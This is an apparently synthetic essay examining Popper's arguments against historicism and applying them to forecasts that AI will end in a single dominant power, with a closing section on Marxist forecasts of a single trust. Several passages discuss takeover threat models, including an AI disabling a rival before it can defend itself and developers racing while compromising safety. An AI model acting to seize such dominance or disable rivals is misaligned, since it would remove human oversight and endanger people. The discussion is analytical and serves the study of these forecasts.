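# Historicism and forecasts that AI will end in a single power

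## Historicism and the claim that AI will end in a single power

Historicism, as the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) used the word, is the view that history follows discoverable laws that let people predict its course. Popper attacked it in *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, mainly targeting Plato, Hegel and Marx. Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar shape. They predict that today's many AI systems, companies and governments will give way to one dominant system or authority. Some writers treat this as certain, some as probable, and others expect many powers to survive. The writer Brian Christian raised the question of inevitability in its broadest form when the online magazine Edge asked its contributors for "the last question": "Is the unipolar future of a 'singleton' the inevitable destiny of intelligent life?" Whether anyone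 can justify such a forecast depends on what counts as a single power and on how firmly the forecaster asserts that one is coming.

### Two meanings of historicism

Popper defined historicism as an approach to the social sciences whose principal aim is historical prediction. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, applied this definition to the Marxist philosophers of Poland. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a historicist also believes that history has a necessary direction and an end-point. The end-point is common but not essential, since Popper also counted as historicists the early Greeks who thought that cities pass from a golden age through decline to collapse. In some versions this cycle repeats, so it has no last stage. Someone can therefore believe that history obeys laws without making an *endpoint claim*, a claim that a historical process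 will finish in one particular state whatever happens on the way. The firmest versions of the forecast that AI will end in a single power are endpoint claims.

Historians mostly use "historicism" in a different sense from Popper's. Iggers (1995), in *Historicism*, traced the German term *Historismus* to notes that the critic Friedrich Schlegel made in 1797, praising a scholar for recognising the unique character of antiquity. In the tradition that grew from this idea, the historian must understand each age in its own terms. Leopold von Ranke, the tradition's best-known figure, called every epoch "immediate to God". Such historians distrust the single line of development that Popper's historicist looks for, so the two meanings are nearly opposite. Katherina Kinzel, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), calls Popper's meaning "quite different" from the others.

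Critics have called Popper's usage idiosyncratic. Iggers thought the charge a little unfair, because Popper kept a separate word, "historism", for the German tradition, and because the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* explained historicism much as Popper had, stressing "lawful development". The word has also long been used as an insult. Paul and van Veldhuizen (2020), in *Introduction*, give two early and opposite examples. In 1857 Rudolf Haym used it against Hegel for doing too little historical research, and nine years later Eugen Dühring used it against scholars who piled up historical knowledge without asking what it was good for. Calling a forecast about AI "historicist" therefore does not settle whether it is sound. One has to ask whether the forecaster relies on a law of history, and whether the forecast would hold without it.

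### What counts as one power

The usual name for a single ruling power in this debate is *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

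The term "singleton" is very loose in another respect. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human being) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. They also include a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who does not, the holdouts gain by joining, and eventually the whole world may act on shared goals without any ruler. A singleton could also contain many different agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background rules that the inhabitants hardly noticed. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI-safety writers gather, points out that a singleton could instead obliterate the civilisation it came to rule. Bostrom groups all these cases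 together because each would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

A world is *multipolar* when it has several independent powers, none able to control the rest. *AI consolidation* is the process by which many AI systems, developers or AI-equipped powers would give way to one. One of these can consolidate without another. One company might drive every other AI developer out of business and still be subject to courts, taxes and armies, so developers would have consolidated without creating a singleton. A world republic that licensed ten thousand competing AI systems would be a singleton even though the systems had not consolidated. Bostrom's moral code is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether one counts agents, of which there would be billions, or ultimate goals, of which there might be one set.

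Much of the writing on AI counts more narrowly. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligences. The outcome is unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also counts AIs, and divides the multipolar side into an oligopoly of a few and a "fully diluted" world of enormous numbers, trading in a market or competing for bare subsistence. Two people who both predict "one power" may mean outcomes as different as a constitution and a catastrophe.

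### Must, if and probably

Forecasts of AI consolidation also differ in strength. Some forecasters hold that it must happen. One of them, writing under a username, is ninjahawk, in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, a self-published simulation project, who calls a single dominant agent "the inevitable long-run attractor" wherever agents can improve themselves. In the simulations an agent's capability *S* grows at the rate

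d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β).

If β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential, and if β is zero, it is exponential. If β is below zero, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. ninjahawk assumes that β drops below zero once an agent's capability passes a certain threshold, and that more capable agents take a larger share of resources, so the first agent to cross the threshold leaves the others behind. Random noise often changed which agent won, but all 300 trials at each level of noise ended with a single winner.

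The claim that this outcome is "inevitable" depends heavily on that threshold. ninjahawk compared two runs that started the same, one with the threshold and one without. At the same moment in both runs, the leader was about 19 million times as capable as its rival with the threshold and 1.55 times as capable without it. The simulations therefore support the more modest claim that one agent pulls far ahead if self-improvement accelerates in this way. They provide no evidence about whether real AI systems improve like that. ninjahawk concedes that the results are numerical rather than formal proofs, and that the model has no spatial structure.

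Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the "if" in plain view. They imagine an AI that wants to disable a rival before the rival can protect itself. The first AI wins, and the outcome is unipolar, when

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the head start that the first AI has over the second. Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 10 days to build a defence. Its defence is ready on day 25, counting from the day the first AI is able to begin planning. An attack that takes 20 days to prepare succeeds, and one that takes 30 days comes too late, so that both AIs survive. The time each AI needs to reach this stage drops out of the comparison, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both. They also assume, in the simplest version, that there are only two AIs, that they meet once and that they cannot bargain. This is a *conditional prediction*, a statement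 that a result will follow if stated conditions hold. It does not commit anyone to the view that the conditions do hold, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that nobody can yet put precise values on the three times.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom considers this "more likely true than not", partly because of a long trend towards larger political units. Millidge thinks the conditions for an AI singleton are restrictive and probably not met, but also thinks it foolhardy to predict such things with any confidence. The two positions may be compatible, since a world republic formed in a thousand years would confirm Bostrom's hypothesis but have no bearing on Millidge's doubt that one AI will outpace and subdue its competitors.

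A conditional prediction becomes a probability once somebody guesses how likely the conditions are. In a case Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through, a person who is confident that the lag will run to months, while attack and defence each take days, should put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 per cent or higher. All the uncertainty in that figure comes from the guesses about timing, and none from the inequality itself.

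Popper argued that history has trends but no laws of development, and that nobody can predict knowledge that people have yet to acquire. This criticism applies fully to the claim that consolidation *must* happen, because ruling out every other outcome requires either a law of development or an assurance that no future discovery will matter. It applies much less to the claim that consolidation will happen if certain conditions hold. Popper accepted conditional predictions in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, extracts from which appear in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* But it is still difficult to establish that the conditions will hold, because attack and defence times depend on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

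"More likely than not" is harder to classify as historicist. Someone who says it need not believe in any law, and a single surprise would not prove the estimate wrong. But the estimate needs grounds, and if they are a trend, Popper's warning applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes the warning as saying that trends may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. That is a reason to hold the estimate less firmly, but it falls well short of showing that the estimate is false. Bostrom's "eventually" also makes the forecast hard to test, because a world that was still multipolar in 2100, or in 2500, would be little evidence against a forecast with no date. Marxists left timing open in a similar way. Jordan recounts that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that Marxism could predict the direction of social processes but not their timing.

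### Direction, endpoint and conduct

People who argue about whether AI will end in a single power tend to conflate three questions: whether the trend toward it is real, whether that endpoint follows from the trend, and whether believing in the endpoint changes what people do.

The question about direction concerns the past and present, so evidence can answer it, though the answer may soon change. Millidge observes that the expectation of a single AI prevailed in the early days of the field and again when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors. Once several laboratories were closely matched, more writers began to argue for many AIs or to assume them. Opinion about the far future seems to have followed the state of the competition at the time. Millidge reasonably adds that people who expect one winner would also expect a close race beforehand, so a close race does not settle which view is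 right.

Power can become more concentrated without ending in a single power. Millidge illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which land brings cities, cities bring science and soldiers, and soldiers bring more land. Against computer opponents, the leading player keeps growing until they win outright. Against other people, the leader usually fails to do this because the weaker players see the threat and ally, and the game often settles into two evenly matched blocs. Millidge grants that such alliances form more readily in games than they did in history, where communication was slow and rulers wanted other things besides relative power. In ninjahawk's simulations, coalitions also held back the leader, but the strongest follower then pulled ahead, and one agent won in every trial. Growing inequality therefore does not decide the ending by itself. Predicting the outcome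 also requires assumptions about how the others respond and how fast the leader can grow.

A belief can change how people act whether or not it is true. Millidge reasons that if the first developer to build a self-improving AI takes everything, it makes sense to race and to compromise on safety as far as winning requires, but if many AIs will coexist, a developer who arrives some months late loses only a little market share. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, adds that an agent who thinks a singleton is possible but *not* inevitable might make an extraordinary investment to control it, or to stop others from doing so. Certainty can lead to less ambitious action. The historicists whom Popper criticised thought politics could only ease the "birth pangs" of a future already on its way.

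A widespread belief that one AI will take over could also help produce a world with several. Racing shortens the leader's head start, which by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality makes a unipolar outcome less likely. Millidge concludes that someone who fears a singleton has a reason to race even with no hope of winning.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts about AI against their results, so older forecasts are useful. Marxists expected history to end in communism, and after the Cold War others expected it to end in liberal democracy. Enough time has passed to ask whether each direction was real, whether the endpoint arrived and what believers did in the meantime. But a failed forecast does not by itself refute a later one of similar form, which may rest on different grounds. Even a single theory can survive a failed prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a criticism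 by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued that if the astronomer Johann Galle had not found Neptune where Newtonian calculations placed it, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an unseen asteroid belt and kept Newton's theory. Older failures are most useful for showing which step of an argument failed, so that readers can check the same step in similar arguments about AI.

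## Popper's two arguments against laws of history

Popper gave two separate arguments that nobody can predict the course of history from its laws. The first is that discoveries change history, and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. The second is that scientists test a law on many instances, but human history has happened only once. A forecast that avoids one of these objections can still be open to the other.

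Popper considered only the later of the two arguments, the one about knowledge, a refutation of historicism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he wrote that the book's main arguments went back to 1935 and showed only that historicism was "a poor method". His motives were also political, and he dedicated the book to the victims of "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Marcuse's review of the book, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), begins by quoting this dedication.

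### The growth-of-knowledge argument

The argument in the preface has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that would support predictions as theoretical physics does.
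5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Few people would deny the first step. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. McDonough also uses the economist Thomas Malthus to show how the first two steps lead to the third. Malthus reasoned from population growth and limited natural resources that mass starvation would soon be unavoidable. People then learned to produce more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus could not have allowed for these advances without knowing about them.

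The argument depends mostly on its second step. If knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow, and Popper found this reasoning convincing as it stood. The best-known illustration, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), shows that predicting an invention in full means inventing it. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster explains the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because the forecaster has just invented it by explaining it.

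The third step is broader than the argument supports, and Popper narrowed it in the same preface. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Unlike Malthus's forecast, a forecast that people will still quarrel over land in 2200 does not obviously depend on future scientific discoveries, though it may be wrong. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular forecast therefore has to ask whether a discovery could change the result.

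### Why no predictor can predict its own results

Popper admitted that calling the second step convincing did not prove it, but claimed to have a proof elsewhere. In that proof, he concluded that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Takács traces the argument to two papers on indeterminism that Popper published in 1950, and reports that Popper derived it from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. A longer version appeared in *The Open Universe*, which Popper had largely finished by 1962 but did not publish until 1982.

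As an informal example, suppose a machine must state on 1 January everything it will know by the end of the year. It is calculating a digit of π that no one has yet worked out, and it will finish in June. If the January statement includes the digit, and the machine reached it by proper calculation, the machine has already made its June discovery. If the statement leaves the digit out, it is incomplete. The machine could guess the digit, with about one chance in ten of being right, but guessing is not a scientific method.

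A faster machine would have the same problem. It might finish this digit on 1 January, but it would then go on to later digits, and the statement would have to include those too. Making the forecast can also change what the machine does. Suppose the machine calculates only digits it does not already have. Once it has put the digit in its January statement, it drops the June calculation, and the forecast that it will announce the digit in June turns out false.

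The machine can still predict that by June it will have found a digit between 0 and 9, and it can give each possibility a probability of one in ten. A second, faster machine might compute the exact digit within hours. Popper's conclusion is consistent with all of this.

Popper extended the result from single predictors to whole societies by treating all of a society's scientists and computers as one large predictor. Some of them may predict what others will find, but together they cannot predict everything they will find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, no society can therefore scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

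The proof holds even if nature contains no chance or disorder. McDonough explains the second step through Popper's belief that the world is less like a clock than a cloud, shapeless and hard to predict. That belief is another reason to distrust long forecasts, but the π machine is as regular as any clock and still cannot produce its June result in January. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, noted that Popper's case against complete predictability would hold even in a world that obeyed Newton's physics. In the same book, Popper also relied on a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In some systems a vanishingly small difference at the start later grows indefinitely large, so no fixed standard of measurement guarantees an accurate forecast.

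### Laws, trends and the "law of evolution"

Popper's older argument starts from the difference between a *law*, a universal statement that holds wherever its conditions are met, and a *trend*, a direction that one process has taken so far. The argument would apply even if people made no new discoveries.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces the passage in which Popper called the evolution of life, or of a human society, "a unique historical process". Many laws operate within such a process, such as those of mechanics, heredity and natural selection, but a description of the whole sequence is a single historical statement rather than a law. A law guessed from a single case may be true, but scientists cannot take it seriously until they have tested it on new cases. In Popper's comparison, someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not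 predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

Popper accepted that a biologist who has seen a thousand caterpillars become butterflies can easily predict that the next one will too. He said that biologists can forecast the life cycles of organisms as long as they ignore the slow evolution of the species. Evolution as a whole is different, because there is no second history of life to compare with the first. Popper (1962) wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that "there exists no law of evolution", only the fact that plants and animals have changed. He thought that people who looked for a law governing the direction of evolution were giving natural law a role they had once given to God.

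Popper explained trends the same way as any other event. An explanation needs at least one law and the *initial conditions*, the particular facts to which the law applies. Popper's example is a thread that breaks. The laws are that every thread of this type has a weight limit and that the limit is one pound. The initial conditions are that this is a thread of that type and that someone hung two pounds on it. The laws imply that the thread breaks only when combined with the initial conditions, since a thread with nothing hanging from it can last for years.

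A trend depends on its conditions in the same way, and ends when they end. Marx had pointed to a trend towards accumulating means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper replied that one would hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that a population might shrink for reasons outside economics, perhaps even because industry harmed people's bodies. The conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends with their own conditions. Popper called the historicist's mistake a belief in "absolute trends", which supposedly continue whatever the conditions. To avoid it, he proposed that people keep trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear. He thought historicists fail to do this, and described the poverty of historicism as partly "a poverty of imagination".

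The remedy can be applied to trends that people have good reason to believe in. A person who expects political units to keep growing, for example, can ask what made larger units worth having and what would make them a burden. If the trend would continue under every circumstance the person can think of, the forecast is better supported than before, though how well supported still depends on how many circumstances they thought of.

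### Eclipses, boilers and black markets

A historicist could reply that since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, a social scientist in 1780 should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

Popper answered that most scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can say that a boiler will explode under certain physical conditions, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. An unconditional prediction also requires the claim that the conditions are present. For example, a doctor who knows that scarlet fever causes a rash can predict one unconditionally after diagnosing the disease.

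A *prophecy*, in Popper's sense, is an unconditional prediction of the future course of history. It may turn out to be true, even if it was based on a dream. Popper objected that historicists do not derive their prophecies from conditional predictions, and could not do so over long periods. Long-term prophecies can be derived that way only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system qualifies because empty space protects it from outside interference and its movements repeat. Society does not qualify, because it changes all the time and its most important changes do not repeat.

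Popper made these requirements too strict. A cup of coffee in a cool room will end up at room temperature, however someone stirs it and whatever path the heat takes. The process is neither stationary nor recurrent, because it runs in one direction and then stops. Predicting its endpoint is still scientific by Popper's own account of explanation, since physicists have tested the law of cooling on many objects and anyone can check that nobody is reheating the cup. A forecast that history will reach a particular endpoint is therefore not unscientific just because it names one. But the forecaster needs a tested law that leads there and a reason to think that nothing will interfere, and both are hard to supply for world history.

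Popper left social scientists plenty to do. They can test economic theories by predicting what will follow under stated conditions. They can trace unintended consequences, as when someone who wants a house in a district helps push up prices there by looking for one. They can also identify what cannot be done. Popper's example, which he called promising but still open to dispute, was that no government can have full employment without inflation. A student of history may even foresee some events to a limited degree by comparing earlier cases, because new religions and new tyrannies arise in partly similar ways.

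Peter Turchin's research programme, cliodynamics, builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them on historical data. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Turchin's distinction between scientific prediction, which tests a theory, and prophecy, such as "life on Earth will end in 2012". Turchin and Popper disagree about how much general principles of history can achieve, but neither wants to use them to make unconditional predictions.

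### The Oedipus effect

A forecast about people can change what they do. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the *Oedipus effect*. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent this, so he doesn't recognize his father when he kills him in a quarrel years later. Without the prophecy, his parents would not have abandoned him, and he probably would not have killed his father.

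The effect can help a prediction come true or defeat it. A rumour that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and then the bank fails. McDonough argues that Marx's forecast helped defeat itself, because his published account of capitalism's weaknesses showed capitalists what they could change to avoid a revolution. This is plausible, but McDonough gives no evidence of how many reforms came from reading Marx rather than from strikes, elections or fear of disorder. The AI developers who race because they expect a single winner would similarly make that outcome less likely by shortening the leader's head start.

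The Oedipus effect makes public forecasting harder, but does not make it impossible. Suppose a radio station announces each morning what percentage of drivers will take a certain bridge, and some drivers then avoid it. Let the announced percentage be *x*, and suppose the percentage who actually take the bridge is

80 − *x*/2.

If the station announces that 80 per cent of drivers will take the bridge, only 40 per cent do. If it announces 40, then 60 per cent do. But if it announces 53⅓, exactly 53⅓ per cent take it, and the forecast is correct even though everyone has heard it. For this to work, the station has to know how drivers react, and the reaction has to stay the same. Listeners to a forecast about history may react with an idea nobody has had before, such as a new kind of alliance or law, and then the growth-of-knowledge argument applies to the reaction.

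Popper thought for a time that the Oedipus effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, as he recalled in a passage from his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that Quotewise reproduces. He later decided that expectations help bring about what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. The abstract of *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistency the effect had created in his work, since he also held that all the sciences share one method. This dispute matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster who ignores the effect will go wrong whether or not it also occurs in biology.

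### Objections to the growth-of-knowledge argument

Philosophers have disputed Popper's reasoning for decades. In 1978 Peter Urbach published a paper titled "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?", a fair question because Popper claimed to have a strict logical proof.

David Gordon attacks that claim in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. Popper in effect defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now, so it is true only by definition that nobody has any of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor telling a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose answer they do not know. The professor's reason is true, but the exam may contain no such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition does not prove that people will discover anything new.

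Gordon is right about this, but the gap is easy to fill. Popper argued that if human knowledge grows, people cannot have tomorrow's knowledge today. Whether it will grow is a question of fact, and Gordon would bet that unknown discoveries will influence history. So the argument is a sound inference from a very safe factual premise, but it does not refute historicism by logic alone, although Popper claimed it did.

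The factual premise raises another problem for Popper. His conclusion that the future is unpredictable assumes that discoveries will go on changing history, which is itself a forecast about history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "extremely likely" on the evidence of the past, a judgment that relies on a trend. Popper's argument therefore contains a weak form of historicism. This does not defeat the argument, because Popper needs to expect only that some important discoveries will come, without predicting their direction. But anyone who accepts the argument accepts that at least one broad forecast from past experience is reasonable, and can hardly dismiss all others on principle.

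#### Knowing the outline without the details

One reply to Popper, which Gordon mentions though he prefers his own, is that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. This reply shows a limit of MacIntyre's example, in which a Stone Age forecaster invents the wheel by describing its parts. The forecaster could instead have predicted just that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction about the growth of knowledge would have come true without the forecaster inventing anything. In many fields people can expect a result without foreseeing the steps to it, as a chess fan may expect the stronger player to win without knowing the moves.

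Gordon also argues that even if nobody can know all the important developments in future history, people may know some of them, and the end of capitalism, which Marxism predicts, might be one. He adds that Popper has an obvious answer but leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably the answer is that some discovery might rescue capitalism. This possibility does not show that capitalism will survive, but a Marxist who claims to know that it will end has to explain why no discovery could prevent that.

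Broad forecasts are safe from the argument only when they do not depend on the missing details. Malthus predicted widespread hunger without naming any particular famine, but his forecast still failed because it depended on how much food farms could produce, and better farming changed that. A clear description also does not show that a thing is possible. People could describe a perpetual motion machine as well as a television, but every attempt to build the machine failed.

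#### Forecasting the growth of knowledge as a whole

An insurer can predict roughly how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. Perhaps the growth of knowledge is similar, with unpredictable discoveries adding up to a predictable total. In the best-known case, the engineer Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip would go on doubling every year for ten years. He later lengthened the doubling period to two years, and manufacturers kept roughly to that pace for decades. They used the forecast to plan their research, so the Oedipus effect may have helped them keep that pace.

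This is a good objection to Popper's second step as he worded it, because someone who correctly predicts the pace of improvement in chips has predicted something about the growth of knowledge by a rational method. But the prediction rests on a trend, which depends on conditions, as Popper described. It also gives a quantity without the content. If a country's laboratories have long produced about 20 important discoveries a year, a forecast of 20 for next year may be excellent, but it can't be used to tell whether one of them will be a vaccine or a weapon, or which laboratory will make it. The forecast helps a great deal if the course of history depends on the total, but not much if it depends on a single discovery.

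#### A predictor outside the system

The faster machine can state the π machine's June result in advance, although the π machine itself cannot, and Popper's proof is limited in a similar way. According to the abstract of *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper claimed that nobody can *completely* predict the growth of knowledge *from within the world*. Such a predictor would need what Rummens and Cuypers call "embedded predictability", which exists in a universe if some part of it, such as a very intelligent being or a powerful computer, can predict all future events there. They distinguish this from prediction by an observer outside the universe, and note that Popper drew a similar distinction in 1950.

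The escape seems useless because nobody who forecasts human history stands outside the universe. Maynard Smith, in the London Review of Books, reached the same conclusion with a different argument, that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold enough information to work out the universe's future.

Forecasters are often outside a smaller system, though. A teacher knows what a class will discover in a chemistry experiment, having already learned the result. An engineer from an industrial country in 1900 could have predicted much of what a country without railways was about to learn. Where knowledge spreads from people who have it to people who do not, its growth is often predictable, and a firm or government that is far ahead may be able to foresee what its followers will find. The leaders' own discoveries cannot be foreseen in this way, because nobody is ahead of them, and these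 discoveries are the ones most likely to upset a forecast for the whole world. An outsider who announces a forecast to the people it concerns also joins their system, and may set off an Oedipus effect.

### Objections to the argument from a single history

Popper's argument about laws and trends has drawn different critics, some of whom accept its core. Rozov (1997), a Russian philosopher who wanted to defend theoretical history, fully endorsed Popper's criticism of people who treat trends as laws, and thought it might deserve to be a methodological rule. Unlike Popper, he concluded that if trends need explaining, historians should look for the laws that explain them.

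Those laws need not cover all of history. Rozov recommended the sociologist Robert Merton's "middle-range" theories, which hold within limits. Light spreads differently through crystals, liquids and gases, and a physicist studying one of them uses the laws for that medium without deriving everything from the most general laws of optics. A historian could likewise study the laws of one type of society, provided that a more general model explains how one type gives way to another. Rozov's main example is the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained long cycles of expansion and contraction among Chinese, European and Russian states by a few fairly simple laws acting together repeatedly. A long historical pattern that occurred only once can therefore come from laws that historians can test on many states.

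Popper could accept most of this. He had already allowed for explained trends, and Collins's laws, if correct, would be conditional statements of the kind he permitted. Rozov also conceded a difficulty that he considered Popper's most serious argument against theoretical history. Several causes usually act at once, some raising a quantity and others lowering it, so historians need measurements to tell which will prevail. For most of the past, they have only fragments of the data they need.

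The Marxist writer George Novack objected that history is less unusual than Popper claimed. His *Understanding History* argues that social relations consist of repeated interactions, so investigators can find regularities in them. This is true of wages, rents and wars, and Popper relied on such repetition in his example of the black market. Novack overstated the disagreement when he read Popper as denying that any economic or political forecast could have a factual basis. Still, repeated events within a process do not make the whole process repeat. We can learn how alliances form from many wars, but we have only one world history from which to learn whether alliances eventually unite the world.

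A single history can still test a law many times. A supposed law that states always grow larger could fail in any century and on any continent, so each century in which states did grow is some evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broader objection by Hudelson (1980), who argued that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist or that people cannot know them. Hudelson seems to be right. Laws about a unique process are hard to confirm, because conditions in one century resemble those in the next, and a run of successes may show only that the conditions lasted. Popper gave good reasons to doubt any particular candidate, but he did not prove that no candidate will ever succeed.

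#### Putting a probability on a trend

A forecaster can avoid claiming a law by giving odds. Popper's proof about predictors does not rule this out, because in Maynard Smith's summary it shows that no calculator can predict its own future *with certainty*. Popper also had no general objection to probabilities for single events. Under his "propensity" theory, which Maynard Smith explains in the same review, a penny's tendency of one-half to land heads is a property of the penny, like its mass. In principle, a historical situation could also have such a tendency.

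The probability is hard to estimate for a trend in world history because the record is short, whereas one can toss the penny a thousand times under much the same conditions. Small differences in the estimate also have large effects over long periods. Suppose a trend has lasted 20 decades and has the same chance *p* of surviving each decade, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving *n* decades is then *p*ⁿ. The table compares two values of *p*.

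| Chance of surviving one decade | Chance of surviving the 20 decades observed | Chance of surviving 50 more decades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 61% |

Two centuries of unbroken success are only weak evidence for the higher value, favouring it by a factor of 2.3. Yet the trend is more likely than not to survive another five centuries at the higher value, and unlikely to at the lower one. Both calculations also assume that the chance stays constant, which Popper told people to question. A forecaster who understands why the trend exists can do better by estimating how likely its causes are to last. That estimate depends mainly on knowledge of the causes and little on the length of the record.

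### The burden that remains on the forecaster

The growth-of-knowledge argument, once repaired, supports the claim that nobody can use scientific methods to work out the full content of discoveries that lie beyond everything people now know. Nobody can therefore be justified in being certain about an outcome that such discoveries might change. The argument about laws and trends adds that the past direction of a single process does not by itself justify predicting that it will continue. Anyone who predicts this must say which conditions sustain the trend and give reasons to expect them to last.

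Neither statement implies that a forecast endpoint won't be reached. But someone who claims that AI development *must* end in a single power has to show that no future discovery could keep several powers in existence. A cheap defence that protects weaker powers from stronger ones, for example, could be such a discovery.

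## The Marxist forecast of a single world trust

In the half-century before the First World War, Marxist economists tried to explain why competition between businesses leaves fewer of them. Some followed this reasoning to its limit, where a single *trust* (a group of firms under one control) would own everything. This is the older forecast most similar to the claim that AI will end in a single power, because in both cases the leading competitors use their advantage to absorb the others. The Marxists disagreed about whether the process would ever finish. Much of what they wrote can now be checked against a century of company statistics.

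### Marx on centralisation

In *Capital*, whose first volume appeared in 1867, Marx described two ways in which capital collects in fewer hands. In concentration, a business grows by reinvesting its profits. This is slow, and it is partly reversed when families divide their fortunes and parts of old businesses split off as new ones. In centralisation, existing businesses merge or take each other over, which requires no growth. If ten mill owners have £1,000 each and one of them ends up with all ten mills, total wealth stays the same but the number of owners falls from ten to one.

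Marx named competition and credit as the main forces behind centralisation. Businesses compete on price, and larger ones beat smaller ones because they usually produce more cheaply. As industry develops, the minimum capital needed to run a normal business also rises. People with less than this crowd into trades that large industry has barely entered, where they compete so fiercely that many go bankrupt. Credit speeds up centralisation because banks and share companies gather savings from across society and make them available to a few large firms. Marx remarked that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to grow rich enough to build one.

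He also said how far centralisation could go. An industry would reach the limit when all the capital in it had merged into a single capital, and a whole society would reach it when all capital belonged to "either a single capitalist or a single capitalist company".

That sentence defines a limit without predicting that anyone will reach it. Marx's prediction comes in a later chapter, *Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation*, where he wrote that "one capitalist always kills many" and that the number of great capitalists keeps falling. But he also argued that large-scale production brings workers together and teaches them to organise. He expected them to take over and establish common ownership while there were still a few great capitalists rather than one. He wrote that capitalism produces this outcome "with the inexorability of a law of Nature".

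### Hilferding's general cartel

By 1900 many German and American industries had formed *cartels*, agreements between firms that keep their separate owners but stop competing on price. Rudolf Hilferding (1910), in *Finance Capital*, argued that one cartel tends to produce others. Hilferding, an Austrian Marxist, used iron as the example:

1. The owners of iron-ore mines form a cartel and raise the price of ore.
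2. The makers of pig iron pay more for ore but cannot charge more for iron, because they still compete with each other and demand has not changed. Their profits fall.
3. Normally, investors would respond by opening new mines until the price of ore fell again. Hilferding thought this almost impossible in industries that need enormous sums to enter, or where the cartel already owns the deposits.
4. The iron makers therefore buy mines of their own, or form a cartel that can bargain with the mines and raise the price of iron. The likely result is a combined monopoly of ore and iron.
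5. The firms that buy iron now have the same problem that the iron makers had, and respond in the same ways.

Hilferding illustrated the transfer of profit with round numbers. In his example, industries with cartels sell goods worth 50 billion to other industries and 10 billion to consumers. The other industries turn what they buy into goods that sell for 60 billion, making a profit of 10 billion. The cartels then raise their prices by a tenth. The other industries now pay 55 billion but still sell for 60 billion, so their profit halves to 5 billion. The cartels' profit rises from 10 billion to 16 billion, with 5 billion of the increase coming from other industries and 1 billion from consumers.

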